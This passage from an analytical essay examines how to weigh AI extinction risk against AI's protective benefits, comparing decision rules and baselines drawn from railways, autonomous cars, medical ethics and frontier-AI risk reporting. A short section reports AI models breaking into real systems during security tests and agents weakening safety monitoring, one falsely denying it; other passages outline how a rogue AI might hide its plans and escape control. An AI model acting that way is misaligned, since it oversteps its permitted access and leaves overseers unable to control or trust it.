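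Advocates often skip some of these steps. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* says that an aligned superintelligence would by definition be "powerful enough to eliminate all further risks". That covers whether the protection could work, but not whether anyone would use it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI into chains of inference, identifies five speakers who argue that superintelligent AI would solve humanity's existential threats. They reason from the threats to the AI's ability to neutralise them. Bostrom more carefully credits only *aligned* superintelligence with making humanity safer from global threats. He suggests that it could advise on the consequences of major decisions and help coordinate efforts to avoid war, but its advice would prevent a war only if governments took it.

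Suppose each step has the same chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, and that a completed chain removes all background risk. With background risk at 5%, the credit shrinks quickly:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four (*f*) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 81% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 66% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 41% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.3% |

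Multiplying like this can also understate the protection. Four steps at 80% each have a 41% chance of all succeeding if they are independent. If a competent government would make several of them succeed together, the chance is higher, and it reaches 80% if the steps all succeed or all fail together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes a similar problem in attempts to put numbers on arguments that an AI system is safe, which often assume without good reason that the parts are independent. An AI might also protect people in more than one way. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being aligned and, if aligned, offers three independent kinds of protection, each needing three further steps at 80%. The chance that at least one of them works is 71%.

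The chain justifies a smaller *f* but not a second discount. An assessor who cuts *f* from 100% to 41% because the steps might fail, and then halves it because the protection is speculative, has counted the same doubt twice. A further discount needs a different reason, which could be the moral view that people are responsible for the risks they create, or evidence that the estimates are biased.

### Extinction as a chain

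Extinction caused by AI also depends on steps that nobody has observed. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes his team's search for ways an AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but that a combination of engineered pathogens, or a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, might kill everyone.

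The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep going without human support. Vermeer argues that an AI would fail if it didn't meet all four conditions, although someone might build a system that does, perhaps unintentionally. Four conditions at 50% each give a 6% chance that all are met, just as they do for protection. An essay in Noema also lists checkpoints on any path to extinction by a rogue AI, and treats them as warning signs that the risk has become more pressing.

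Other writers think AI could cause extinction more easily. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would not need to act quickly, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. Extinction also does not have to be the AI's objective. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes an example from Bostrom in which an AI with an unrelated goal builds so many mines and power plants that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues for considering a wider range of mechanisms than many people in the AI safety debate do. Each extra route to extinction raises *p*, just as each extra kind of protection raises *f*.

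Some sceptics object that nobody can estimate the dangers of superintelligence because it is too hard to imagine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. But an optimist could use the same reasoning to argue that defences nobody can yet describe may also become real.

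Both chains also depend on the AI being very capable. A system that could design a vaccine for any new disease within days could probably design the disease too. So it is hard to credit an AI with ending pandemics while dismissing extinction by the same AI as science fiction, and equally hard to argue that an AI could outwit all of humanity but never protect it.

Causing extinction is easier than preventing it in some ways and harder in others. A single uncontrolled system might be enough to cause extinction, whereas protection has to keep working for the whole century. But an AI trying to cause extinction has to reach every isolated community, while an AI protecting humanity from extinction only has to keep enough people alive to rebuild the population, a number Vermeer puts at a few thousand. These differences affect the estimates of *p* and *f*, but they don't support a general rule of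 giving one of them less weight.

### Three ways to decide

Suppose background risk is 5%, and experts can say only that *p* is between 1% and 10% and *f* is between 0% and 80%. The table shows the change in total risk, in percentage points, if the developer launches.

| AI risk (*p*) | *f* = 0 | *f* = 40% | *f* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.95 | −1.03 | −3.01 |
| 3% | +2.85 | +0.91 | −1.03 |
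| 5% | +4.75 | +2.85 | +0.95 |
| 10% | +9.50 | +7.70 | +5.90 |

An expected-value calculation weights each possibility by its probability. If every value in the two ranges is equally likely, the average total risk after a launch is 8.3%, or 3.3 points above the background level, so the developer should not launch. More optimistic weights can reverse this conclusion. If *f* is 80% and *p* is either 1% or 10%, launching lowers the average risk only if the probability that *p* is 1% is at least 66%. If *f* is 40%, that probability must be at least 88%.

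Expected value requires probabilities, and some people think nobody has them for AI. Cass Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) deals with cases where people can describe the possible outcomes but not how likely they are, and mentions AI as a possible example. For such cases, an article in Lawfare recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case, and calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants it. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) is more cautious, arguing that the rule generally makes people worse off but is attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

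How maximin applies here depends on what counts as a worst case. The worst outcome is extinction whether or not the developer launches, so comparing outcomes gives no answer. Comparing total risks favors not launching, because the risk could be as high as 14.5% with the AI, compared with 5% without it. The result is the same whenever *f* might be zero, however small *p* is. Maximin then gives no credit for possible protection, which makes it equivalent to the strict added-risk test.

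One argument for worst-case reasoning compares it to buying insurance. Sunstein (2003) observes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. Giving up AI differs from paying a fixed premium because it leaves the 5% background risk in place. For the same reason, the AI example falls outside a restricted version of maximin that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed. Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's version applies only if the precaution requires little sacrifice and guarantees that people will avoid the catastrophe.

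Steel also points out that some writers interpret precaution as minimax regret, which can conflict with maximin. Under minimax regret, a decision-maker compares the most by which each option could turn out worse than the best alternative, and chooses the option with the smallest maximum. In the example, launching could turn out up to 9.5 points worse than not launching, and not launching up to 3.01 points worse than launching, so both rules rule out the launch. But if experts could narrow *p* to between 1% and 3%, the rules would give different results. Maximin would still rule out launching, because its worst case would be 7.85%, against 5% for not launching. Minimax regret would select launching, because it could turn out at most 2.85 points worse than not launching, while not launching could still turn out 3.01 points worse than launching.

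A burden of proof instead makes the developer responsible for resolving the doubt. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends this approach because it makes firms research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed. He denies that it ignores trade-offs or demands zero risk. If the developer in the example had to prove that launching would not raise total risk, it would need to show that *f* was at least 19% for a *p* of 1%, or at least 59% for a *p* of 3%. If *p* were above about 4%, even an *f* of 80% would not be enough.

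Many proposals would require the developer to prove something else. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI's benefits could justify its risks only if the chance of an existential catastrophe were negligible, for example under 0.001% a century. The lowest *p* in the example is a thousand times higher. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Neither proposal requires a comparison with the extinction risk humanity would face without AI.

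### Whether precaution also forbids a ban

Sunstein's main objection to strong precautionary rules is that they forbid every option. Requiring extensive tests of new medicines protects people from unsafe drugs, but also denies patients drugs that might have saved them. Avoiding nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A rule against any plausible threat to life therefore forbids both an activity and its restriction.

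The same problem arises with AI. A rule against any course that might plausibly lead to human extinction would forbid launching the AI. It would also forbid banning it, since humanity might then die out in a pandemic that the AI would have stopped.

Advocates of precaution sometimes reply that the rule should apply only above some minimum level of evidence or probability. Steel notes that this fails whenever the precaution's own side effects also exceed that minimum. Others reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a ban is a government action, so Steel argues that the government is also responsible for the harm the ban causes. That distinction may still help a developer who decides not to launch.

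Steel's solution has two conditions, consistency and efficiency. Under consistency, the version of the rule used to support a precaution must not also count against it. Under efficiency, the precaution chosen must be the least burdensome one that meets the consistency condition. Suppose the rule is to restrict any option that could leave total risk more than 5 points higher than the alternative. Launching could raise total risk by 9.5 points, while a permanent ban could leave it about 3 points higher than launching would have, so the rule restricts the launch and allows the ban. If *p* is between 1% and 3%, no limit works, because any limit low enough to stop the launch also stops the ban.

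A temporary ban can pass even then. At the yearly rate that gives 5% a century, ten years without AI expose humanity to about 0.5 percentage points of background risk. A limit of one percentage point would therefore stop the launch but allow a ten-year ban, provided that the ban ended on time and did not create new dangers. So Sunstein's objection is much weaker against delays than against permanent bans.

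Vermeer rejects a shutdown for a different reason. He argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up because of a highly uncertain catastrophe. His argument concerns benefits in general, most of which do not count in the net-change test.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Developers have reported several cases of AI models acting outside their permitted limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. ABC News reported in October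 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied having done so.

These cases directly caused unauthorised access and weaker oversight, not loss of life. They are relevant to extinction only because escaping limits and evading monitoring are early steps on the path that Vermeer describes. They provide little evidence about the later steps, such as whether an AI could survive without people. The public record may also be incomplete. LawAI, a research institute, considers voluntary company reports insufficient and wants incident reporting to be mandatory.

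Some of the clearest evidence that AI can do protective work comes from software security. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the finalists' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. This work protects mainly against lesser harms, since cyberattacks alone are very unlikely to kill everyone. Better security could matter for extinction if it kept a hostile AI out of laboratories or weapons systems, but it would then lower *p* rather than background risk.

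Biosecurity is more closely related to extinction risk, and the evidence there is mixed. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), used AI to redesign harmful proteins. Many of the new versions got past the software that DNA manufacturers use to detect dangerous orders. After the researchers and suppliers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The improvement closed most of a gap that AI design tools had opened, so it does not count towards *f*.

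Some protection against pandemics does not depend on advanced AI. In 2025 RAND studied respirators, air cleaning, detection networks and protected spaces as defences against three kinds of catastrophic pathogen. If such measures halved background risk from 5% to 2.5%, the break-even risk for an AI that removed 80% of the remaining risk would fall from 4% to 2%. The measures could also lower *p*, because they would protect people from a pathogen whether a person or an AI had released it.

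None of these findings measures *p* or *f*. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, and nobody has yet observed an AI system preventing an extinction. The incidents and defences show what current systems can do, but the estimates in the net-change test still depend on judgement about systems that do not exist.

### Who makes the estimates

When the evidence is this thin, it matters who makes the judgement. Steel describes the typical case for precaution as a short-term gain, often for an influential party, set against an uncertain or distant harm. An AI company estimating how much its own product reduces risk fits this description well.

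Slight optimism at each step can have a large effect. Suppose the true chance of each protective step is 70%, but the developer puts it at 90%. In the first table, *f* rises from 24% to 66%, and break-even risk rises from 1.2% to 3.3%. If the developer also puts each of Vermeer's four conditions at 50% when the true figure is 70%, its estimate of *p* falls from 24% to 6%. No single estimate would look absurd, so an outside reviewer would need to check every step. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the regulator, not the company, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen.

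A financial interest does not make an argument wrong, and people without one can reach the same conclusion. Haggstrom reads recent papers by Bostrom and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguments for faster AI development, and he criticises both men for them. Of the two, only Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and that is no reason to doubt Bostrom's calculations.

Estimates of the danger can be biased too. Sunstein argues that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, fear unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones, and overlook the side effects of precautions. All three could lead people to overestimate the danger of AI compared with the danger of doing without it. Precaution can also serve commercial interests. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked precaution to hold back American competitors that relied more on genetically modified crops.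 A large AI company might likewise support a burden of proof that it could afford to meet but its smaller rivals could not.

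## How a baseline is chosen

A claim that a project makes extinction more likely is incomplete until someone specifies the baseline for comparison. Four baselines are common. A historical baseline is how things were before the project. A no-action baseline is how things would turn out if the agent did nothing. A moralised baseline is how things would turn out if everyone acted as they should. A best-alternative baseline is the best result that someone could have brought about instead.

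### One project, four worlds

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to join rivals who are already building advanced AI. It is more careful than they are, so the risk of extinction over the century is 8.5% if it joins and 9% if it stays out. If nobody built advanced AI, the risk would be 5%. If all the developers went slowly under an international agreement, it would be 4%. In this made-up example, joining looks helpful if the baseline is 9% and harmful if it is 5% or 4%.

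| World used for comparison | Kind of baseline | Risk in that world | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds advanced AI | Historical | 5% | 3.5 points worse |
| Coordinated, slow development | Moralised, or best alternative | 4% | 4.5 points worse |
| Rivals build without this developer | No action | 9% | 0.5 points better |
| Current trajectory, which includes this developer | Forecast of present plans | 8.5% | No change |

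The historical baseline needs an extra assumption about the future, because risk over the coming century depends on conditions during that century. The 5% figure is based on the assumption that the old conditions, without advanced AI, last for another hundred years.

The no-action baseline depends on who is deciding. If one developer does nothing, its rivals carry on and the risk is 9%, but if all developers do nothing, the risk is 5%. A company deciding for itself and a government deciding for the whole industry can therefore both use a no-action baseline and reach opposite conclusions.

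The best alternative also depends on who is choosing. No single developer can bring about an international agreement, so the 4% world may seem irrelevant to its decision. But suppose that it could stay out and campaign for an agreement, with a probability *q* of success, and that joining would forfeit this chance. The risk if it stayed out would be

4% × q + 9% × (1 − q)

which is below 8.5% whenever *q* is above 10%. A developer that considers only joining or quietly staying out may have missed its best option.

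The last row compares the project with itself. If the forecast already includes the project, the net change in risk from joining is zero, and it would still be zero if the risk were 50%.

### What it means to harm someone

Philosophers who study harm face the same choice of baseline. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) notes that the dominant accounts of harm are counterfactual. In the simplest version, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. This explains how death can harm people even though they are no longer there to suffer, since they lose the life they would otherwise have had. The net-change test makes the same kind of comparison, but of risk instead of well-being.

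The account has a problem when a second cause would soon have done the same harm as the first. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack, and that a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack he would have lived only a millisecond longer, so the account implies that it barely harmed him. Likewise, if one developer's AI killed everyone on Monday, and a rival's would have done so on Tuesday, then by this account the first developer would have deprived each person of only one day of life.

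In a case from Alastair Norcross, the second cause is the agent's own temper. An angry man who has learned in anger management not to dismember people chokes a philosopher instead. Since he would otherwise have dismembered the philosopher, the account implies that the choking did no harm. David Boonin accepts this implication and compares the case to one in which a police officer takes four quarters from an unlocked car to feed its expired meter, when he would otherwise have written a $25 ticket.

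The natural reply is that the angry man could have walked away, even though he would not have. If the baseline is what an agent would otherwise have done, a worse second choice makes the agent's conduct look better. A developer that had planned to launch with no safeguards could present a launch with weak ones as a benefit to humanity.

Comparing the act with the best alternative avoids this problem but sets a demanding standard. A rescuer who pulls nine people from a fire when she could have saved ten falls short of it. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, proposes prioritizing the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. People could still disagree about whether an international agreement is relevant to one company's decision.

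The counterfactual account also has difficulty with inaction. Suppose Batman decides to keep some golf clubs that he had meant to give to Robin. Robin would have been better off with them, but Batman hardly seems to have harmed him. Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, defends the account partly by arguing that merely failing to benefit someone is not an event. But a decision is an event, and in the developer example, the decision to stay out leaves the risk 0.5 points higher than joining would have. The account can therefore make staying out look like the harmful choice. A supporter of the added-risk test would answer that the rivals impose that risk.

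There may also be no fact about what would otherwise have happened. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) argues that if physical processes involve chance, the standard way of working out such facts leaves the value of any event wildly indeterminate. The net-change test avoids part of this problem by comparing probabilities. It doesn't require knowing which outcome would have followed, but it does require a judgment about how the rivals would behave.

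A historical baseline needs no such guess, and *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of it. But it gives odd results when things are already changing. Suppose a patient's condition would improve with medicine and stay the same without it. A thief who steals the medicine leaves the patient no worse off than before. A doctor who slows a fatal illness without stopping it leaves her patient worse off than before, although she has helped him.

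Robert Nozick argued in his 1969 essay *Coercion* that a baseline can depend on what ought to happen as well as on what normally happens. In one of his examples, a man who beats his slave every morning says he will skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating or owning anyone. Nozick thought the moral baseline was the right one here because the slave would prefer what ought to happen to what normally happens.

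By the same reasoning, people threatened by an AI race could reject 9% as the baseline, because the rivals should not be imposing that risk. But a moralised baseline requires agreement about what everyone should do. Someone who thinks the developers should cooperate will choose the 4% world, and someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI will choose the 5% world. Someone who thinks careful developers have a duty to join will choose 8.5% and find nothing wrong with joining. Each baseline depends on the moral judgement that the comparison was supposed to support.

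### Railways

European railways have used two rules with different starting points. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* describes the French rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system. Only the total matters, so a new railway may have more accidents of one kind if it has fewer of another.

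The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the death rate due to technology, broadly defined to include work, machines, transport and sport. In developed countries this rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, and the rule sets it at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Twenty systems that each added this maximum would double the children's rate.

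The rules can conflict. Suppose a new railway exposes people to a yearly risk of death of 2 in 100,000 and replaces one with a risk of 3 in 100,000. It passes GAMAB because it is safer than the old railway, but it fails MEM because its risk is twice the allowance. If the old railway's risk were 1 in a million and the new one's were 5 in a million, the new railway would fail GAMAB but pass MEM.

MEM resembles the threshold form of the added-risk test. Applied to extinction, the same allowance would total about 0.1% over a century, whereas joining adds 3.5 percentage points compared with a world without AI. The allowance is still 1,000 times looser than Stuart Russell's proposed ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year, and it was meant for transport accidents, which leave nearly everyone alive.

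GAMAB makes sense only if the existing system is acceptable. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) points out that the EU's method for assessing changes to railways assumes the current situation is safe. The European Commission also based its first railway safety targets on existing performance, to prevent safety from declining in any member state. That is reasonable for railways, where serious accidents are rare. A 5% risk of extinction is much harder to accept as a starting point, and superintelligence has no existing equivalent to serve as a baseline.

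Under the EU method, an operator can also show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice or by estimating the risk directly. For a technical failure that could directly cause a catastrophe, a rate of at most one in a billion per operating hour is low enough. But van Veen warns that most of the data for an entirely new system would be "educated guesses".

Even where a comparison is possible, a company cannot choose the most dangerous competitor as its standard under GAMAB. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Under EU railway rules, earlier changes to the same part of the system also count towards whether a new change is significant, so that a series of small changes cannot escape a full assessment.

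Researchers have proposed similar comparisons for everyday uses of AI. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider an organisation that wants to replace one of two human reviewers of applications with a language model. They compare the new process with the old one because nobody knows which past decisions were correct. They acknowledge that people usually accept an existing process because it has not failed badly or nothing better is available, and rarely measure its risks. A claim to be "no worse than baseline" can be true even when both systems are dangerous, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the baseline is often a system nobody formally certified.

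### Self-driving cars

Germany adopted a net comparison for self-driving cars, with limits on how it could be used. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, concluded that licensing the technology was justified only if it promised less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". If it did, the commission did not consider accidents that engineers could not prevent a reason to keep the cars off the road. It added that introducing them might even be a duty.

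But the commission also forbade offsetting one victim against another, and said that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not. It thought that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if the programming lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, in an argument close to Johann Frick's. Suppose self-driving cars saved 100 passengers a year but killed 20 more pedestrians. There would be 80 fewer deaths a year, but the cars would not meet this condition, because pedestrians would be in more danger.

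"Human driving" is an ambiguous baseline. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes an industry paper that compares automated cars with an average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The industry paper also defines acceptable risk partly as risk that is acceptable to the company developing the car. Koopman and Widen object that this seems to give developers too much say.

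*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a stricter comparison in UN and EU rules, which refer to a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. These are moralised baselines, because they describe how people should drive. Suppose that human drivers cause eight deaths per billion kilometres overall, and careful ones cause four. Automated cars that cause six would be safer than actual traffic but fail the stricter standard, so regulators who insisted on it would keep cars that would save lives off the road.

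German law sets several different standards for automated cars. Nolte and colleagues found that one provision of the implementing regulation requires the cars to be safer than human-driven ones, while another requires only that they do not significantly increase the usual danger of local traffic. Other provisions forbid the cars to endanger life at all, which would ban them if a court took the words literally. Manufacturers need to know which comparison to test for, and the law leaves this uncertain. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes "safe enough" as an argument and "not just a number".

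### Medical research and regulation

Medical ethics gives more weight to the best available alternative. David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net risks test, in which an ethics committee compares each procedure in a study with the alternatives open to the participant. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* defines net risks as those without a compensating direct benefit to the participant.

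Suppose that patients in a trial take a new drug and have an extra scan. If the drug is better than nothing but worse than the standard treatment, the difference between the drug and the standard treatment is a net risk. The scan helps only future patients, so all of its risk is net risk. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that ordinary medical care should involve no net risk to the patient, while research may involve a little. Benefits to other people may justify a net risk, but they do not cancel it, whereas under the net-change test they would.

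*The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* describes component analysis, the method Charles Weijer and Paul Miller prefer. It separates procedures meant to help the participant from those that serve only the research, and applies different standards to each. Under this method, the benefits of one procedure can never justify the risks of another. Wendler and Franklin Miller consider the line between the two kinds of procedure unclear, and Weijer and Paul Miller answered them in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007).

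Both methods examine procedures one at a time, and a regulator could examine AI products the same way. Suppose a company wants to launch a vaccine-design tool together with an autonomous system that might escape human control. A single figure for the package would set the lives saved by new vaccines against the risk from the autonomous system, even though those lives would be no reason to launch that system if the company could release the tool separately.

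Research that offers a child no medical benefit is commonly limited to "minimal risk", which also needs a baseline. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* says that an American national commission compared research with the daily lives or routine examinations of "healthy children". The federal rules left the threshold undefined, so each review board had to interpret it. A child in a war zone faces great danger every day, so comparing research with that child's own life would permit risky experiments on children who are already badly off. According to *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, South Africa avoids this by comparing research with life in a stable society instead.

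Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, rejects routine medical examinations as the standard because children benefit from them. Binik also rejects a comparison with the risks of charity work because infants do none, so the rule would exclude them from research. Binik argues that daily life is a better standard because its risks are part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and a meaningful life. On this view, a danger is not acceptable merely because it is common. Kent objected to the asteroid test on similar grounds.

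American regulators usually compare a proposed rule with a future in which they take no action. In Circular A-4, issued in 2003, the White House budget office asks agencies for their best assessment of how the world would look without the rule, including changes in markets and other regulations. The D.C. Circuit used similar reasoning in the fuel-economy case. The circular recommends considering more than one baseline if several are reasonable and the choice would greatly affect the result. A developer that followed this advice would have to publish the 3.5-point increase along with the 0.5-point reduction.

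### When every developer passes

A no-action baseline suits a regulator because its rule covers a whole industry. For a single company, the same baseline leaves everyone else's decisions in place. Suppose three equally careful developers are involved, and the risk of extinction depends on how many of them build advanced AI:

| Number of developers building | Extinction risk over the century |
|---|---|
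| None | 5% |
| One | 9.5% |
| Two | 9% |
| Three | 8.5% |

If each developer assumes that the other two will build, each finds that joining lowers the risk from 9% to 8.5%, so all three pass the rivals test. Their assessments add up to a reduction of 1.5 points, although together they have raised the risk by 3.5 points compared with a world without AI. The missing increase comes from the step from no developers to one, which none of them counts because each assumes that the others have already taken it.

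The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that several events can harm people together even if none does so alone. In the version Neil Feit developed, the group responsible is the smallest set of events without which people would have been better off. This fits the present case closely. Removing one developer raises the risk to 9%, and removing two raises it to 9.5%. Only removing all three makes people safer, so all three together are responsible, even though each one separately lowers the risk.

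The idea works less well if the first launch kills everyone, because the other launches then never happen and cannot belong to a group of events that caused harm. In cases like this, Feit would include in the group whatever existed that would have led to the later event, such as the rivals' plans and preparations. But plans do not guarantee a launch, since a government might have stopped it. *Plural harm* argues that Feit's version of the idea and a more recent one are both fatally flawed.

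A regulator deciding on all three projects together could avoid the problem by comparing 8.5% with 5%, or with the 4% that an agreement would achieve. It would not need a theory of group harm to do this. A company deciding alone would first have to justify treating its rivals' plans as fixed, since each rival may be building because it expects the others to build.

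## A world without AI and the current trajectory as baselines

A baseline of a world without AI does not depend on rivals' plans, so their recklessness cannot make the standard easier to meet. Suppose the rivals in the earlier example became so reckless that the risk if this developer stayed out rose from 9% to 20%. If joining brought it down to 19%, the developer could claim a one-point reduction, but the total would still be 14 points above the 5% risk in a world where nobody builds advanced AI. The comparison also covers all of AI's effects on extinction risk, including through any wars or pandemics it prevents.

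Critics object that nobody can choose a world without AI any more. AI systems already exist, and developers cannot recall the open-weight ones because anyone can download and copy them. A government could at most stop further advances, and a comparison over a whole century assumes that the government never lets development resume.

### Never built, or frozen

A world in which nobody ever built AI differs from one in which AI stays at its 2023 level. The public had GPT-4 by the end of that year, so people in the second world would have capable chatbots and whatever dangers came with them. A ban passed today would freeze AI at a higher level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a halt of this kind, which would stop dangerous advances but leave people the safe AI applications they have now.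 The halt would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risks, so it is closer to waiting than to never building AI.

The table uses made-up figures for a project that would bring total extinction risk over the century to 7%.

| World used for comparison | Risk in that world | Effect of the project |
|---|---|---|
| AI never built | 5.0% | 2.0 points worse |
| AI frozen at its 2023 level | 5.1% | 1.9 points worse |
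| AI frozen at today's level | 5.5% | 1.5 points worse |
| Permanent ban with a 20% chance of collapse, after which total risk is 15% | 7.4% | 0.4 points better |

Only the last row describes something a government could attempt, and in that row the project looks slightly safer than the ban. The project would be the more dangerous choice if the ban's chance of collapse were below about 16%. The order of the first three rows is also uncertain, because today's AI might help defenders more than attackers.

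So the critics are right that a world without AI is a poor guide to what to do next, but it can still be a good baseline for measuring what AI has already done. Similarly, inspectors can compare a polluted river with a clean one and hold factory owners responsible for the difference, even if nobody can return the river to its condition before the factories came.

A historical baseline needs care even as a measure, because the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic was 0.1% a year in 2023. By 2030, cheaper laboratory equipment alone would raise it to 0.3%, and advances in AI since 2023 bring it to 0.4%. AI appears to add 0.3 percentage points if 2030 is compared with 2023, but only 0.1 if it is compared with a 2030 in which AI had stayed at its 2023 level. Judge Williams made the same correction in the fuel-economy case when he told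 the agency to compare two versions of the same year.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

When AI companies decide whether to release a model, they usually estimate its marginal risk and rarely estimate extinction risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that increase risk the most.

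Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of making a working biological weapon without AI and a 1.8% chance with the most helpful model on the market. A new model would raise this to 2%. Its developer could correctly report an increase of either one percentage point from the pre-AI baseline or 0.2 points from the post-AI baseline. A reader who saw only "0.2 points" could not tell that AI had doubled the group's chance of success.

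Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying their baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described some of the differences in its 2025 paper *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. At that time Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model's risk before adding safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models.

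*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still uses the post-AI baseline, stating that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The framework also warns that a comparison at the time of release does not show how much harm the model could cause later, and it advises developers to test again after any material change, such as giving the model new tools.

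There is a good argument for using the post-AI baseline to decide whether to withhold a particular model. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another model, withholding this one may protect nobody. But that argument works only for harms where a second source of help adds little to the first.

### Loss of control

Since loss of control cannot happen without AI, its risk under a pre-AI baseline is zero, or very nearly zero if the baseline includes 2023 models. Marginal risk then equals absolute risk, so a developer that uses this baseline has to report the full probability that its system escapes control.

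When the baseline includes existing AI systems, the marginal risk of a new system can be much smaller than the total risk. If existing systems together carry a 3% risk of an irreversible loss of control and a new system raises it to 3.4%, the marginal risk is 0.4 percentage points. The other 3% remains, but no developer's report includes it.

Risks of this kind also tend to add up, because every uncontrolled model is a separate opportunity for disaster. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second such model could double the probability. Several escaped models might also exchange code and strategies, which could make them harder to control than each would be alone. A second model that helps terrorists may add less risk, since a terrorist may need only one.

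The zero applies only to loss of control. Total extinction risk without AI is not zero, because wars and pandemics remain.

### The current trajectory

The current-trajectory baseline is the future people should expect if everyone, including the decision-maker, carries on as now planned. Its main attraction is realism. A government considering a new safety law needs to know what will happen without it, which depends on the laboratories that exist and the systems they intend to build. A comparison with a world without AI could make a law that halved the danger look like a failure, because humanity would still be less safe than if nobody had built AI.

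The current trajectory is a problematic baseline because it changes over time. If forecasters put extinction risk over the century at 6% one year and at 10% three years later, a project that would bring the total to 9% fails the first comparison and passes the second, even though it is no safer. People may have grown used to a more dangerous future, or other developers may have become more careless.

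The baseline can also contain the decision-maker's own plans. As the four-world example showed, a project that is already in the forecast appears to change nothing. Leaving out only the next release avoids this, but developers can still raise the total a little at a time. Suppose a regulator forbids any release that adds more than a 1% risk of extinction, and a developer makes ten releases that each add 0.5%. Every one passes. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.995 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 95.1%, so the total risk is

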